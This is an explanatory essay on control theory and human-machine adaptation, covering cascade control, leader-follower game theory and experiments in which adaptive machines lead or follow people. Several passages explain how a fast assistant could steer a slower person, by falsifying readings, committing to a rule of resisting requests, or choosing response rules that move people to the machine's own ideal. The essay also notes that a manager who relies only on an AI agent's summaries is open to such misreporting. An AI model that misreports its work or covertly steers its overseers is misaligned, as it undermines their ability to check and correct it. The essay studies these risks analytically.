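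People can also avoid many conflicts in advance by adopting conventions, such as driving on the right in the United States. In a discussion in *Closed Loop* (Ford, Forssell and colleagues, 1993), Marken pointed out that the choice of side is fairly arbitrary and works as long as everyone makes the same one. Powers was less optimistic about broader standards. People may all agree on "helping the poor", for instance, but can still conflict because they disagree about what counts as help and how much is enough.

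The equations still apply when one controller adopts the other's reference, because only the references change. If the person at the cart changes their reference to 30 centimetres, the cart moves from 28.7 to 29.7 centimetres and the total force drops from 203 newtons to about 30. If the machine's reference changes to 20 centimetres instead, the cart moves to 19.8 and the total force drops to about 20 newtons. Either change ends the conflict, but the cart's final position differs by about 10 centimetres.

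The equations don't determine which of the two will give way. Braun and colleagues treat effort as something people try to reduce, and a person pulling with 87 newtons will soon want to stop. A machine won't ease off to save effort unless its designers make it do so. In a long conflict, the person will therefore probably give way, even if they could have won by holding out until the machine reached its limit. Both then aim for the machine's reference, and a later test would find them in perfect agreement. Designers can prevent this by capping the machine's force, or by making it adopt the person's target when it meets steady resistance. The outcome is harder to predict when both partners are learning about each other, since each then adapts to the other's changes.

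The person must also realise that there is a conflict before they can give way. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* describes a blindfolded player in a game of "hot and cold". One friend is guiding the player towards a red ball and another towards a green one. If the player can tell their voices apart, they can easily follow one and ignore the other. If not, they hear "warmer" and "colder" together and may reach neither ball. Taylor also notes that controllers in conflict don't perceive the conflict, only a variable that won't move. A person at the cart could easily mistake the machine's push for a stiff spring and pull harder.

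## Does the faster part direct the slower one, or the reverse?

The person at the cart could end the conflict at once by turning down the machine's reference. Engineers often build systems in which one controller sets another's reference. In *cascade control*, the output of a slow outer controller is the reference of a fast inner one.

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives the example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The operators care about the composition of the product, which changes slowly. A composition controller compares it with the target and sets the target for a temperature controller, which sets the target for a flow controller. The flow controller opens or closes a valve. If the pressure behind the valve rises, the flow controller corrects the flow before the temperature changes much. It is the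 effective regulator for disturbances of this kind, but the slower temperature controller sets its target.

This works well only with enough *time-scale separation*, meaning that the inner loop settles long before the outer one moves much. Suppose the flow controller has a time constant of 10 seconds, which is the time it takes to close 63% of any gap. In 40 seconds it closes 98%, so a temperature controller with a time constant of at least 40 seconds can work as if the flow always matched the value it sets. Skogestad recommends that the outer loop's time constant be between 4 and 10 times the inner loop's, and warns that at a ratio of about 3 or below the two loops start "fighting".

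The figure of 4 can also be derived algebraically. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the time constants of the outer and inner loops, the behaviour of the pair depends on the solutions of τ₁τ₂*s*² + τ₁*s* + 1 = 0. The solutions are real only if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4, and otherwise the pair oscillates. The drawback of separating the loops is that each added layer has to be slower than the one below. With four layers, a ratio of 10 between neighbours and a fastest loop of 10 seconds, the slowest loop has a time constant of about 2.8 hours.

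Large systems often have a slow outer controller and a fast inner one. *Thinking Fast and Slow* (2017) describes how, in the power grid, a slow process chooses which power stations will run, and fast controllers correct the remaining gaps between supply and demand. The outer controller sets the target because its output is the inner controller's reference, not because it is slower. Skogestad notes that a cascade can run with the outer loop faster than the inner one, although this makes it harder to tune and loses some of the benefits.

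Which part compensates can also depend on how long an observer watches. In some industrial plants, a small, fast valve and a large, slow one affect the same quantity. The small valve corrects a disturbance within seconds. A slower controller then moves the large valve until the small one has returned to the middle of its range, ready for the next disturbance. An observer would call the small valve the effective regulator after watching for ten seconds, but would choose the large one after comparing the morning with the evening.

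### Levels of control in a person

In Powers's hierarchy, higher levels set the references of lower ones, as in a cascade with many levels. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy, gives the example of a person who wants to be successful and so aims to meet deadlines. That aim leads them to stay late at work, which in turn sets targets for their movements.

*The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) lists the eleven levels of perception that Powers proposed, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and systems of belief. Someone typing "hello" controls the order of the letters by controlling key presses, and controls the key presses by controlling finger positions and muscle tension. The lower levels have to be faster, because nobody can perceive a sequence of key presses before perceiving the individual presses.

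Marken describes a 1960 demonstration by Powers, Clark and McFarland. A participant holds one arm straight out while the experimenter presses lightly down on the hand. The participant has to lower the arm as quickly as possible when the experimenter signals with a brief extra push downwards. The arm always pushes up first, and electrical recordings show that the muscles do this actively. The fast loop that holds the arm's position opposes the push before a slower loop can change its reference position.

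Marken and Powers later had people use a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target, and reversed the effect of the mouse without warning. Participants at first moved the mouse the wrong way, so the error grew faster and faster, as it did in a simple control model. About half a second after the reversal, they began moving it the right way and recovered, while the model's error kept growing. Marken concludes that a slower system had changed how the fast one responded to errors.

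These experiments are good evidence that people have faster and slower control processes, and that the slower ones can redirect the faster ones. They don't establish Powers's eleven levels. Marken has timings for only four of them, from a test in which people watched numbers alternating between two places on a screen. People could recognise individual numbers when they appeared at 20 a second in each place, but could follow their order only at about four a second overall, and the rule that generated them only at about one a second. These differences are large, but the measurements rely on what people reported seeing.

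### What it means for one part to follow another

Mathematicians describe a system with a slow part *x* and a fast part *y* like this:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *y*)

*εy*′ = *g*(*x*, *y*)

The prime means "rate of change", and *ε* is a small positive number. Dividing the second equation by *ε* shows that *y* changes faster when *ε* is smaller. If *x* stood still, *y* would soon settle at a value where *g*(*x*, *y*) is zero. This value depends on *x*, so we write it as *h*(*x*). When *x* moves slowly, *y* stays close to *h*(*x*).

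Suppose *g*(*x*, *y*) is *x* − *y*, so *y* settles at *x*. If *x* rises by one unit a second and *ε* is a tenth of a second, *y* rises at the same rate and stays a tenth of a unit behind. If *ε* is a hundredth of a second, *y* stays a hundredth of a unit behind.

A theorem by the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov generalizes this. *Multiscale malaria models and their uniform in-time asymptotic analysis* (2023) explains that, as *ε* shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches that of a simpler system in which *h*(*x*) replaces *y*. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* add that the remaining error is roughly proportional to *ε*. Skogestad connects this with the engineers' rule of thumb, since ratios of 4 to 10 correspond to an *ε* of 0.25 to 0.1.

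The theorem requires the fast part to be stable and to start close enough to its settled value to be drawn towards it. *Justification of quasi-stationary approximation in models of gene expression of a self-regulating protein* (2019) states that the shortcut can fail if the fast part's steady state is unstable. If *g* were *y* − *x* instead of *x* − *y*, then *y* would still be at rest when it equalled *x*, but even the smallest gap between them would grow rapidly, so the fast part would not follow the slow one.

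In *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (2017), the German physicist Hermann Haken draws a bolder conclusion from this kind of mathematics, arguing that a few slow variables, called order parameters, "enslave" the many fast parts of a system. When an audience starts clapping in rhythm, the rhythm is the order parameter. A change in the rhythm changes everyone's clapping, but one person clapping out of time hardly alters the rhythm.

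Haken thought that the influence ran both ways. The members of the audience together produce the rhythm that each of them follows, which Haken called circular causality. *Self-organization and circular causation as synergetic foundations of social interaction* quotes an earlier passage that compares the fast parts to puppets and the order parameters to puppeteers, and adds that the puppets also act on the puppeteers. Haken also warns that the idea is "seductive" because it seems to apply to everything.

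Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, distinguishes two meanings of "enslave." It may mean only that a few slow variables are enough to *describe* the system, or it may mean that those variables *cause* the fast parts to behave as they do. Drawing on the philosopher Achim Stephan, Schmietendorf points out that the descriptive claim doesn't establish the causal one. On the philosopher Mark Bedau's account, for example, the rhythm's influence on each clapper is just the combined earlier influence of the other clappers. Tikhonov's theorem likewise lets a mathematician leave *y* out of the description without showing that *x* controls *y*.

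### The fast part's response rule

When *y* has settled, the equation for the slow part becomes:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*))

The variable *y* has gone, but its response rule *h* is still there, and it can determine where *x* goes. Suppose *x* is the position of a slider that starts at 10. A person moves it in whatever direction and at whatever speed an assistant recommends, so *x*′ = *y*. The assistant instantly updates its recommendation as the slider moves:

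| Assistant's rule, *h*(*x*) | Recommendation at the start | Where the slider goes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 − *x* | Up by 10 per minute | 20 |
| 30 − *x* | Up by 20 per minute | 30 |
| *x* − 20 | Down by 10 per minute | Down, ever faster |
| 0 | Stay | 10 |

In all four cases the recommendation depends only on the slider's position, so mathematically the fast assistant follows the slow person. But the assistant's rule determines where the slider ends up. The person in this example is easy to lead because they have no target of their own.

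In cascade control, engineers choose a response rule that makes the inner loop follow the setpoint it receives from the outer loop. The slow part of a distillation column directs the fast part because of both this rule and the difference in speed. An equally fast inner controller with a different rule could drive the column to a different state.

### An offset and a false reading

A person with their own target can cope with some, but not all, interference from a fast assistant. For example, a person might want to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. Its temperature matches the setting on a dial, as long as nothing else heats it. The person checks a display now and then, and turns the dial a little up or down until the display reads 20.

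An assistant with its own small heater now adds 5°C. The display shows 25°C, so the person turns the dial down to 15, which brings the greenhouse back to 20°C. The person may not know the assistant exists, but they have cancelled its effect just as they would cancel the effect of a sunny day.

Suppose instead that the assistant runs the display, which shows 10°C less than the true temperature. The person turns the dial up until the display reads 20°C and is satisfied, although the greenhouse is at 30°C.

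| Heat added by the assistant | Shift in the display | Dial settles at | Display | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 20°C | 20°C |
| 5°C | None | 15 | 20°C | 20°C |
| None | −10°C | 30 | 20°C | 30°C |
| 5°C | −10°C | 25 | 20°C | 30°C |

If the assistant adds *a* degrees of heat and shifts the display by *b*, the dial settles at 20 − *a* − *b* and the true temperature at 20 − *b*. The true temperature therefore depends on the shift, but not on the added heat or on how fast either side acts. A person who adjusted the dial once a day would end up at the same temperature as one who adjusted it every minute, and an assistant a thousand times faster would have no more effect. A separate thermometer protects the person because it shows the true temperature.

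Speed does matter if the interference keeps changing. If the assistant's heater added 10°C every other minute and the person adjusted the dial over several hours, the person could cancel only its average effect. The dial would settle near 15, and the greenhouse would swing between 15°C and 25°C.

An accurate reading is also not enough if the assistant has its own target, because the person and the assistant are then in conflict, as in the cart example. Suppose the assistant's target is 30°C and it can add up to 25°C. The person sees 30 on an accurate display and turns the dial down to zero, but the greenhouse is still at 25°C. The person therefore needs independent sensing to know that something is wrong, and enough authority to correct it.

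Common designs differ in how well they protect the slow part. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes AI systems in which each layer treats the layers beneath it as a body that it senses through and sends commands to. The lower layers run much faster and pass up a simplified view of the world. This leaves the higher layers with much less detail to process, but they receive only the information that the lower layers pass up. A manager who learns about an AI agent's work only from the agent's summaries is in the same position as the person with the shifted display.

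The distillation column is safer because its outer controller measures the product directly. If the temperature sensor read 10 degrees too low, the temperature controller would overheat the column by 10 degrees. The product's composition would change, and the composition controller would lower the temperature reference until it was right again. An error in the composition measurement would go uncorrected unless someone tested the product another way.

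### Leading by moving slowly

The person in the greenhouse only reacts to the display. A slow part that learned how a fast one would respond could use those responses to its advantage. In game theory, the player who commits first while anticipating the reply is the *leader*, and the player who replies is the *follower*. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the slower player leads under certain conditions.

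Some people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. Some Uber drivers, for example, have agreed to log off at the same time. The pricing algorithm detects a shortage of drivers and raises fares, and the drivers then log back on. The drivers can plan around the algorithm because it reacts almost instantly.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses a rule *θ*, such as the settings of a spam filter, and a group of agents chooses an action *μ*, such as the wording of their emails. The decision-maker tries to minimize its loss *L*(*μ*, *θ*), and the agents try to minimize theirs, *R*(*μ*, *θ*). Time is divided into epochs. In each one, the slower side updates its choice once, and then the faster side updates its own many times.

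Suppose the owner retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week. Most of a week's emails will meet a filter that has already adapted to them, so the spammers gain little from wording that would beat today's filter. They do better to choose the *μ* that minimises *R*(*μ*, *θ*(*μ*)), where *θ*(*μ*) is the filter's best reply to *μ* and plays the same role as *h*(*x*) in the slow part's equation. If the owner updated the filter only every few months, the spammers would adapt to the filter, and the owner would have to anticipate them.

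Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the decision-maker is much slower than the agents, play approaches the outcome in which the decision-maker leads. When it is much faster, play approaches the outcome in which the agents lead. A company that can choose how often to update its algorithm can therefore choose its role. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each side always has exactly one best reply to the other's choice.
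- The faster side has time to get very close to its best reply within each epoch.
- The slower side learns from experience, so that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice, taking the other side's replies into account.
- The losses change smoothly. For the decision-maker to lead, its loss after the agents' reply must also be convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley to descend into.
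- The agents' speed is fixed, and the decision-maker can measure it.

Much depends on the assumption about learning. Spammers who kept writing the perfect email for last week's filter would be slow without getting the benefits of leadership. Learning can also take a long time. In the proof for a slow decision-maker, halving the bound on its average excess loss takes sixteen times as many epochs. The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, which at one a day would take 137 years. They involved no people, so they can't show whether a person would learn to lead a fast machine. Testing that would require experiments that pair the two.

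Leading isn't always an advantage. If one side's gain is the other's loss, replying is never worse than committing first. In other games, both sides can prefer the same one to lead. One of Zrnic and colleagues' examples is a decision-maker that predicts an outcome from a score that people can inflate by up to a fixed amount. The decision-maker multiplies the score by a weight, and people want the highest prediction they can get. In a simple version, with the natural spread of scores set to 1 and no random noise, the decision-maker's best replies are:

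| Inflation of the score | Best weight | Rise in people's predictions | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose that people can inflate their scores by up to 2. When they follow, they face a fixed weight and inflate as much as they can, so a decision-maker that expects this chooses a weight of 0.2. When they lead, they learn that more inflation makes the decision-maker give the score less weight, and they stop at 1. Both sides are then better off. The example is rather special, because a decision-maker that could subtract a constant from everyone's score would remove this uniform inflation completely. But it shows that a fast, responsive machine can cause the people leading it to inflate their scores less.

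If both sides want to lead and both can choose their speed, each has a reason to be the slower one. Zrnic and colleagues suggest this could prevent any interaction, because each side would wait for the other to respond.

The theorem assumes that the fast side only looks for the best reply to the current situation, but the fast side can also lead by choosing a response rule in advance. The Uber drivers lead the pricing algorithm on a given evening, but the company wrote the algorithm months earlier and can rewrite it once it notices the trick. The company can therefore lead the drivers, even though its algorithm replies to them. An AI that could commit to a rule of its own, such as always resisting a certain request, might lead a slower person in the same way. The model also assumes that both sides see their own losses correctly. If the spammers counted their clicks on a dashboard run by the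 filter's owner, the owner could steer them toward almost any choice by misreporting the clicks.

### Does a small part of the brain steer the rest?

The human brain may contain a small part that sets targets for a much larger one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides it into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of its volume, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, the learning subsystem's output is useless at first and improves with experience, using rewards from the steering subsystem. A human and a squirrel may have similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the human's might reward gaining the respect of others.

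Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a similar account, in which the cortex is a general learning machine and the steering subsystem is a relatively fixed set of evolved rules. The steering subsystem can react very quickly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which could be a diving bird, and makes the animal run. The steering subsystem is slow only in that its rules change little over a lifetime, while the learning subsystem keeps adapting to them. In the equations' terms, the rules are close to a slow *x* and the learned habits to a fast *y*.

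Several kinds of evidence support the division. Recent atlases of brain cells have found the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. We would expect this if the deep structures hold many special-purpose circuits while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a few general designs, but it doesn't show which part sets the targets. Experiments that intervene in the brain provide more direct evidence. Neuroscientists can make a well-fed mouse eat within minutes by activating a group of hunger neurons in its hypothalamus, much like turning up a thermostat. Byrnes also points to highly intelligent people with very unusual social drives, which suggests that intelligence doesn't fix what a person wants.

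The steering subsystem also has some sensory input of its own. Visual information goes both to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, and taste and smell have similar double routes. Byrnes thinks this is because the genome can't connect a fear of birds to the right neurons in the cortex, since those neurons acquire their meanings only through learning, so the brainstem needs its own bird detector. No such detector exists for debts or exam grades, so for anything abstract the steering subsystem has to rely on signals from the part it is supposed to steer.

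A steering subsystem can be very hard to override when its readings are accurate. People who try to hold their breath as long as they can usually have to give in to the urge to breathe. But that urge depends mainly on carbon dioxide in the blood, and much less on oxygen. Swimmers who breathe hard and fast before a dive shift the reading by lowering their carbon dioxide, so the urge comes late and some lose consciousness underwater. Artificial sweeteners also shift a reading, though much less dangerously, because they taste like sugar but supply hardly any energy.

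A hunger striker defeats the target even though the hunger signals arrive and are correct. Learned political aims seem to have overridden an inborn drive. Byrnes would probably dispute this, because on his account even high ideals grow out of inborn social drives. In that case, one of the steering subsystem's targets has overridden another. It is hard to see what observation would settle the matter, because almost any behaviour could be traced back to some drive.

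Contraception is a less clear case than it looks. It prevents the reproduction that the sex drive evolved to promote, but people can still satisfy the drive, so the steering subsystem's own target is intact. Weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide go further, because they let the large, learning part of the brain adjust the small, steering part. People take them because they have decided to eat less, and the drugs reduce hunger partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

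## What happened when people were paired with machines that adapt?

Zrnic and colleagues used only simulations to test whether a slow learner can lead a fast one. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) put people in a loop with simple learning programs. Its three experiments, with 20 people in each, used the same game and differed only in how the machine learned.

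### A game with two numbers

Each participant moved a mouse or a finger sideways to set a number *h*, from −1 at the left edge of the browser window to 1 at the right. The machine set its own number, *m*. Together the two numbers determined a *cost* for each side, which that side had to keep as low as possible:

- Person's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125
- Machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

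Participants saw a bar whose height represented their own cost, and their task was to keep it as short as possible. The screen didn't show the machine's number. The program might swap left and right at the start of a trial so that participants couldn't memorise the best position. The participants were online volunteers who earned $2 for a session of 10 to 14 minutes.

The person does best when *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.7, and the machine does best when both are 0. But the person controls only *h* and the machine only *m*, so the outcome depends on how they respond to each other. The person's best reply to any fixed *m* is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best reply to any fixed *h* is *m* = *h*. Both equations hold only when *h* and *m* are −0.2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

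The person can do better by leading. If the machine always copies *h*, the person in effect chooses both numbers, and their cost becomes 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest when *h* is 0.2. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader makes the best choice given how the follower will reply.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
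| Person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A faster machine became the follower

In the first experiment, the machine closed a fixed fraction of the gap between its number and the participant's sixty times a second. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven fractions, from 0 to 1. At 0, the machine's number stayed at −0.2. At 0.003, the machine took about five and a half seconds to close 63% of a gap, and at 1 it copied the participant's number immediately.

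The participants' average position was statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium when the machine didn't move, and from the Stackelberg equilibrium when it copied them immediately. As the machine's speed increased between these two extremes, their average shifted from the first equilibrium to the second. The faster machine therefore left the participants better off, and according to the equations, its own cost function had the same value at both extremes.

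People managed this without knowing anything about the machine by watching the bar. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the participant tries −0.1. If the machine hasn't moved yet, the participant's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the bar grows and the participant goes back. If the machine copies the move at once, the cost falls to 0.116 and the participant keeps going. With a fast machine, the bar shows the effect of each move after the machine has responded, so the participant can lead it by trial and error.

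This result depends on people exploring in that way. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if the participant had also followed the slope of their cost for the machine's current number, the machine's speed would not have affected where the pair settled. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, where both players were people and presumably adapted at similar speeds, pairs tended towards the Nash equilibrium.

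### A model of the person made things worse for the machine

In the second experiment, the machine started with the copying rule and tried to improve it by learning how the participant responded. In each of ten rounds, it played two 20-second trials that differed only in a small constant added to its number. It compared the participant's typical positions in the two trials to find how far *h* moved when *m* changed, then adopted the rule that would minimise its cost if the participant kept responding the same way.

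In the first round, as calculated from the equations, the participant lowers *h* by 0.2 for each unit that *m* rises, so the machine changes its rule from *m* = *h* to about *m* = 1.17*h*. According to its model, this should cut its cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But the new rule gives the participant a reason to move further right, to 0.24, and the machine's cost rises to 0.0305.

After many rounds the two sides approach what economists call a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, in which each side's model of how the other responds is correct. At this equilibrium, *h* is about 0.28 and *m* about 0.37. The person's cost is 0.060, the lowest so far, while the machine's is 0.043, more than double its starting value. The participants' results moved toward this equilibrium. By the end, the machine's rules were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones, although the values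 were still slightly short of the predictions.

The machine accurately estimated how people responded, but it wrongly treated those responses as fixed when they depended on its own rule.

### A machine that led by choosing its rule

The machine in the third experiment had no model of the participant. It used a rule of the form *m* = *L* × *h*, starting again with *L* at 1, and played one trial with that value and another with a slightly different one. It then compared its own costs in the two trials and moved *L* in the direction that had lowered them. A participant who always minimises their own cost would respond like this:

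| Machine's *L* | Person's best *h* | Resulting *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 (about 0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

When the rule raises *m* by 5/11 of a unit for each unit of *h*, the participant's best choice is exactly the machine's ideal. When both numbers are 0, moving *h* to the right raises the participant's cost at a rate of 0.133 per unit, while raising *m* lowers it at a rate of 0.293 per unit. Since 5/11 of 0.293 is 0.133, the two effects cancel. The participant sees the bar grow whichever way they move, so they stay where they are.

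Game theorists call this a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, because the leader commits to a rule for replying instead of a single number. If the machine could only commit to one number, its best choice would be −0.08, which would cut its cost from 0.020 to 0.016. With a rule, it can cut its cost to zero.

After ten rounds, the participants' average position was close to the machine's ideal. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the machine's rules had not quite reached 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting rule, nine different machine ideals and different cost formulas. Each time, people moved to the machine's ideal.

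Throughout, the participants responded in almost exactly the right way to make the bar small. Their final cost was higher than when the machine copied them, but lower than at the Nash equilibrium. In a survey covering all the experiments, most participants rated their performance as closer to perfect than to failure.

The machine responded to the mouse within a sixtieth of a second, faster than the participant reacted, but it changed its rule only after each pair of trials, about every 40 seconds, long after the participant had settled. The machine became the leader by learning slowly about its rules, although reacting faster had made it a follower. Slow learning was not enough on its own, because the machine in the second experiment also updated its rule after every pair of trials and ended up worse off. The successful machine judged each rule by how well it did under that rule once the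 person had responded.

A participant who understood this could have resisted by holding *h* at 0.2 in every trial, whatever the bar did. The machine would then get its lowest cost by copying them, and *L* would stay at 1. The person would be the leader, though the bar would be slightly taller whenever the machine tried a different rule. But the participants had no reason to suspect that their behaviour in one trial would affect the next. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who reasoned about policies could reduce the machine's advantage, and that the machine could respond by reasoning at a higher level still. None of their participants seems to have started such a contest.

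### When the display leaves out the machine's reply

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adaptation speed again, with up to two numbers per player. For each of the person's numbers, the Nash equilibrium was −0.25 and the Stackelberg equilibrium was 0.25. Thirty people played each version, and the size of a circle showed them their current cost.

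When the machine closed a thousandth of the gap to its best reply at each step, people's typical choices were near the Nash equilibrium. At a tenth they were near the Stackelberg equilibrium, and at a hundredth they were about halfway between the two. The machine did best on its own objective at this middle speed, but this was because the experimenters had happened to put its ideal halfway between the two equilibria.

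Another 30 people saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor instead of the circle, with lighter dots where their cost would be lower. This extra information moved people towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them.

This is probably because the program calculated the map as if the machine's number would stay the same, which could mislead someone. Suppose that in the game with the bar, both numbers are at 0.2 and the person's cost is 0.080. A map would show a cost of 0.058 at 0.1, but if the person moves there and a fast machine copies them, their cost is 0.084. Isa and colleagues suggest that people trusted the map more when the machine was slow, because the map was then nearly accurate, and relied on the colour under the cursor when the machine was fast.

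A crude display that includes the machine's reply can therefore be more useful to a person leading a fast machine than a detailed display that omits it. Unlike the false display in the greenhouse example, this map had dots that were all correct when the program drew them.

### A helper that doesn't know what the person wants

A machine that leads by choosing its rule doesn't have to pursue its own goals. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) used a similar method to find what a person wanted. The intended applications include exoskeletons, which could help people walk with less effort but usually can't measure that effort directly.

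In the simplest version, the person's cost is ½*h*² + ½*m*², so both numbers should be 0. The participant sees the cost as a circle, but the machine sees only the participant's position. It keeps a guess about the best pair of numbers. Suppose it has guessed correctly that *h* should be 0, but wrongly that *m* should be 0.64. Each round has two trials:

1. The machine holds its number at 0.64. The participant makes the circle as small as possible by moving to 0, and the machine keeps 0 as its guess for *h*.
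2. The machine now adds to its number whatever the participant adds to theirs. If the participant moves left to −0.32, the machine's number falls to 0.32 and the cost halves, from 0.205 to 0.102. Going further left would increase the cost again, so the participant stops there. The machine takes 0.32 as its new guess for *m*.

In the next round the guess falls to 0.16, then to 0.08, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. The participant gives up some comfort to pull the machine's number in the right direction, and the machine moves its guess to match.

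Eighty people played this version, ten for each of eight starting guesses, and another 60 played versions with two numbers for one or both players. In every version, the machine's guesses quickly approached the person's ideal and closely matched the simulations. Participants had to get near the best position to pass the attention checks, so the sample included only people who could do the task.

This program and the one that led people to the machine's ideal both commit to a rule, wait for the person to settle and then change the rule. The other program used the person's response to reduce the quantity the machine was set to minimize, so the machine set the reference. This program moves its estimate in the direction the person pulls, so the person sets the reference even though the machine chooses all the rules. A participant watching the screen would have had little chance of telling the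 two programs apart.

*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) includes a proof for its method. Each time the helper changes its rule, it keeps the previous pair of numbers available, so a person who finds no improvement can stay where they are. According to Isa's poster on the work, the gap between the person's cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks on average by at least a fixed proportion per round. If the proportion were 20%, about a tenth of the gap would remain after ten rounds. When the person's behaviour is noisy, some error always remains.

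The proof requires three things of the cost and the helper's rules:

- The cost changes smoothly.
- The cost slopes noticeably wherever it is above its minimum, so there is no flat place to get stuck. Mathematicians call this the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.
- The helper tries rules that let the person move in useful directions.

The helper's designers must also choose how strongly it responds and how long it waits. A weak response slows progress, while a strong one amplifies noise. A longer wait gives the person time to find their best reply.

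The poster reports an experiment with 80 people, again ten for each starting guess. They may be the same 80 people as in the 2025 paper. Isa and colleagues also tested the helper with a software agent learning to balance a pole on a cart, and found that it worked there too.

All of this relies on people moving towards what is best for them. A walker with an inefficient habit would give an exoskeleton misleading information, and the exoskeleton would adapt to the habit. The experimenters avoided this problem by choosing what participants should minimize and displaying it on a screen. In daily life, what a person is trying to minimize may be hard to see, and it can change as they get tired or change their mind.

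*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) mathematically models a person whose preferences keep changing. The person knows their current preference, but the assistant can only infer it from indirect signals, so the two have to develop a shared code. If both changed their behaviour all the time, neither could learn what the other's actions meant. In the paper's solution, the person rarely changes how they signal and the assistant adapts quickly, which would suit a slow person and a fast assistant.

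### Sharing a movement with a robot

The games above lasted about 15 minutes, and each machine was a few lines of arithmetic that controlled one or two numbers. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) studied a physical task with a more sophisticated machine. Thirty healthy young adults wore a robotic exoskeleton on the right wrist, which carried a 1-kilogram load. They bent the wrist up and down to keep a cursor on a moving target.

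The robot modeled the person as trying to limit both tracking error and effort. It estimated how much weight the person gave to error compared with effort from the last few moments of movement. It then calculated the Nash equilibrium between the person and itself for the next stretch of the target's path, applied the first command and repeated the calculation.

The robot acted to minimize a combination of its tracking error, its own effort and the person's effort. The designers could adjust the weight on each effort with a setting that ran from 0, where the robot mainly saved its own effort, to 1, where it mainly saved the person's.

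Hafs and colleagues first asked ten participants to alternate between tracking actively and letting the wrist go limp. The robot's estimate of how much they cared about error rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active, and dropped quickly when they went limp. The other 20 participants tracked with the setting at 0.5 and were not told how hard to try. They used less force and made smaller errors than when they tracked unaided. About 74% of the variation in the robot's estimates came from differences between people, and the rest from differences between trials by the same person, so people seem to have had fairly stable personal styles.

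The same 20 people then tried four settings (0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1). At each higher setting the person did less of the work and the robot did more, but the position error did not change detectably. Someone who measured only how well the pair followed the target would have missed a large shift in which of them was compensating.

The highest setting, 1, also changed how people behaved. People who worked harder than average at one of the lower settings tended to do so at the other lower settings, but this pattern disappeared at 1. Hafs and colleagues conclude that the robot took the lead while people became more passive and more alike. Coordination, measured by how closely the person's and the robot's forces rose and fell together, was better at 0.5 and 0.7 than at either extreme.

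The experimenters showed the person a target on the screen and gave the robot the same one. The study therefore shows that a machine's design can change how much a person compensates, but it didn't test whether the design can change what the person aims for. The robot's model also tended to underestimate the force people would use, with a typical error of about 0.3 newton-metres. Hafs and colleagues interpret people's adjustments as evidence that people behave much as game theory predicts, but simply easing off when someone else lifts the load would produce part of the same pattern.

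### Brain signals and copilots

A brain-computer interface needs a *decoder*, a program that translates brain signals into movements. A decoder that keeps learning can adapt to the individual and to signals that drift over time. But the user is also learning, and each can interfere with the other's learning.

Suppose a user wants to move a cursor 10 centimetres and sends a signal of strength 10. The decoder multiplies it by 1.2, so the cursor goes 12 centimetres. If only the user corrects the error, they send 8.3 next time and the cursor hits the target. If only the decoder corrects it, the decoder multiplies by 1 and the cursor also hits the target. But if both make the full correction, the cursor goes only 8.3 centimetres. Both then correct in the other direction and the cursor goes 12 centimetres again, and this can continue indefinitely. If each makes half the correction, the cursor lands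 almost exactly on the target.

The user and the decoder have the same target in this example, and their only problem is that both correct the same error. Designers can't set how fast a person learns, but they can slow the decoder's adaptation until the combined correction is no longer too large.

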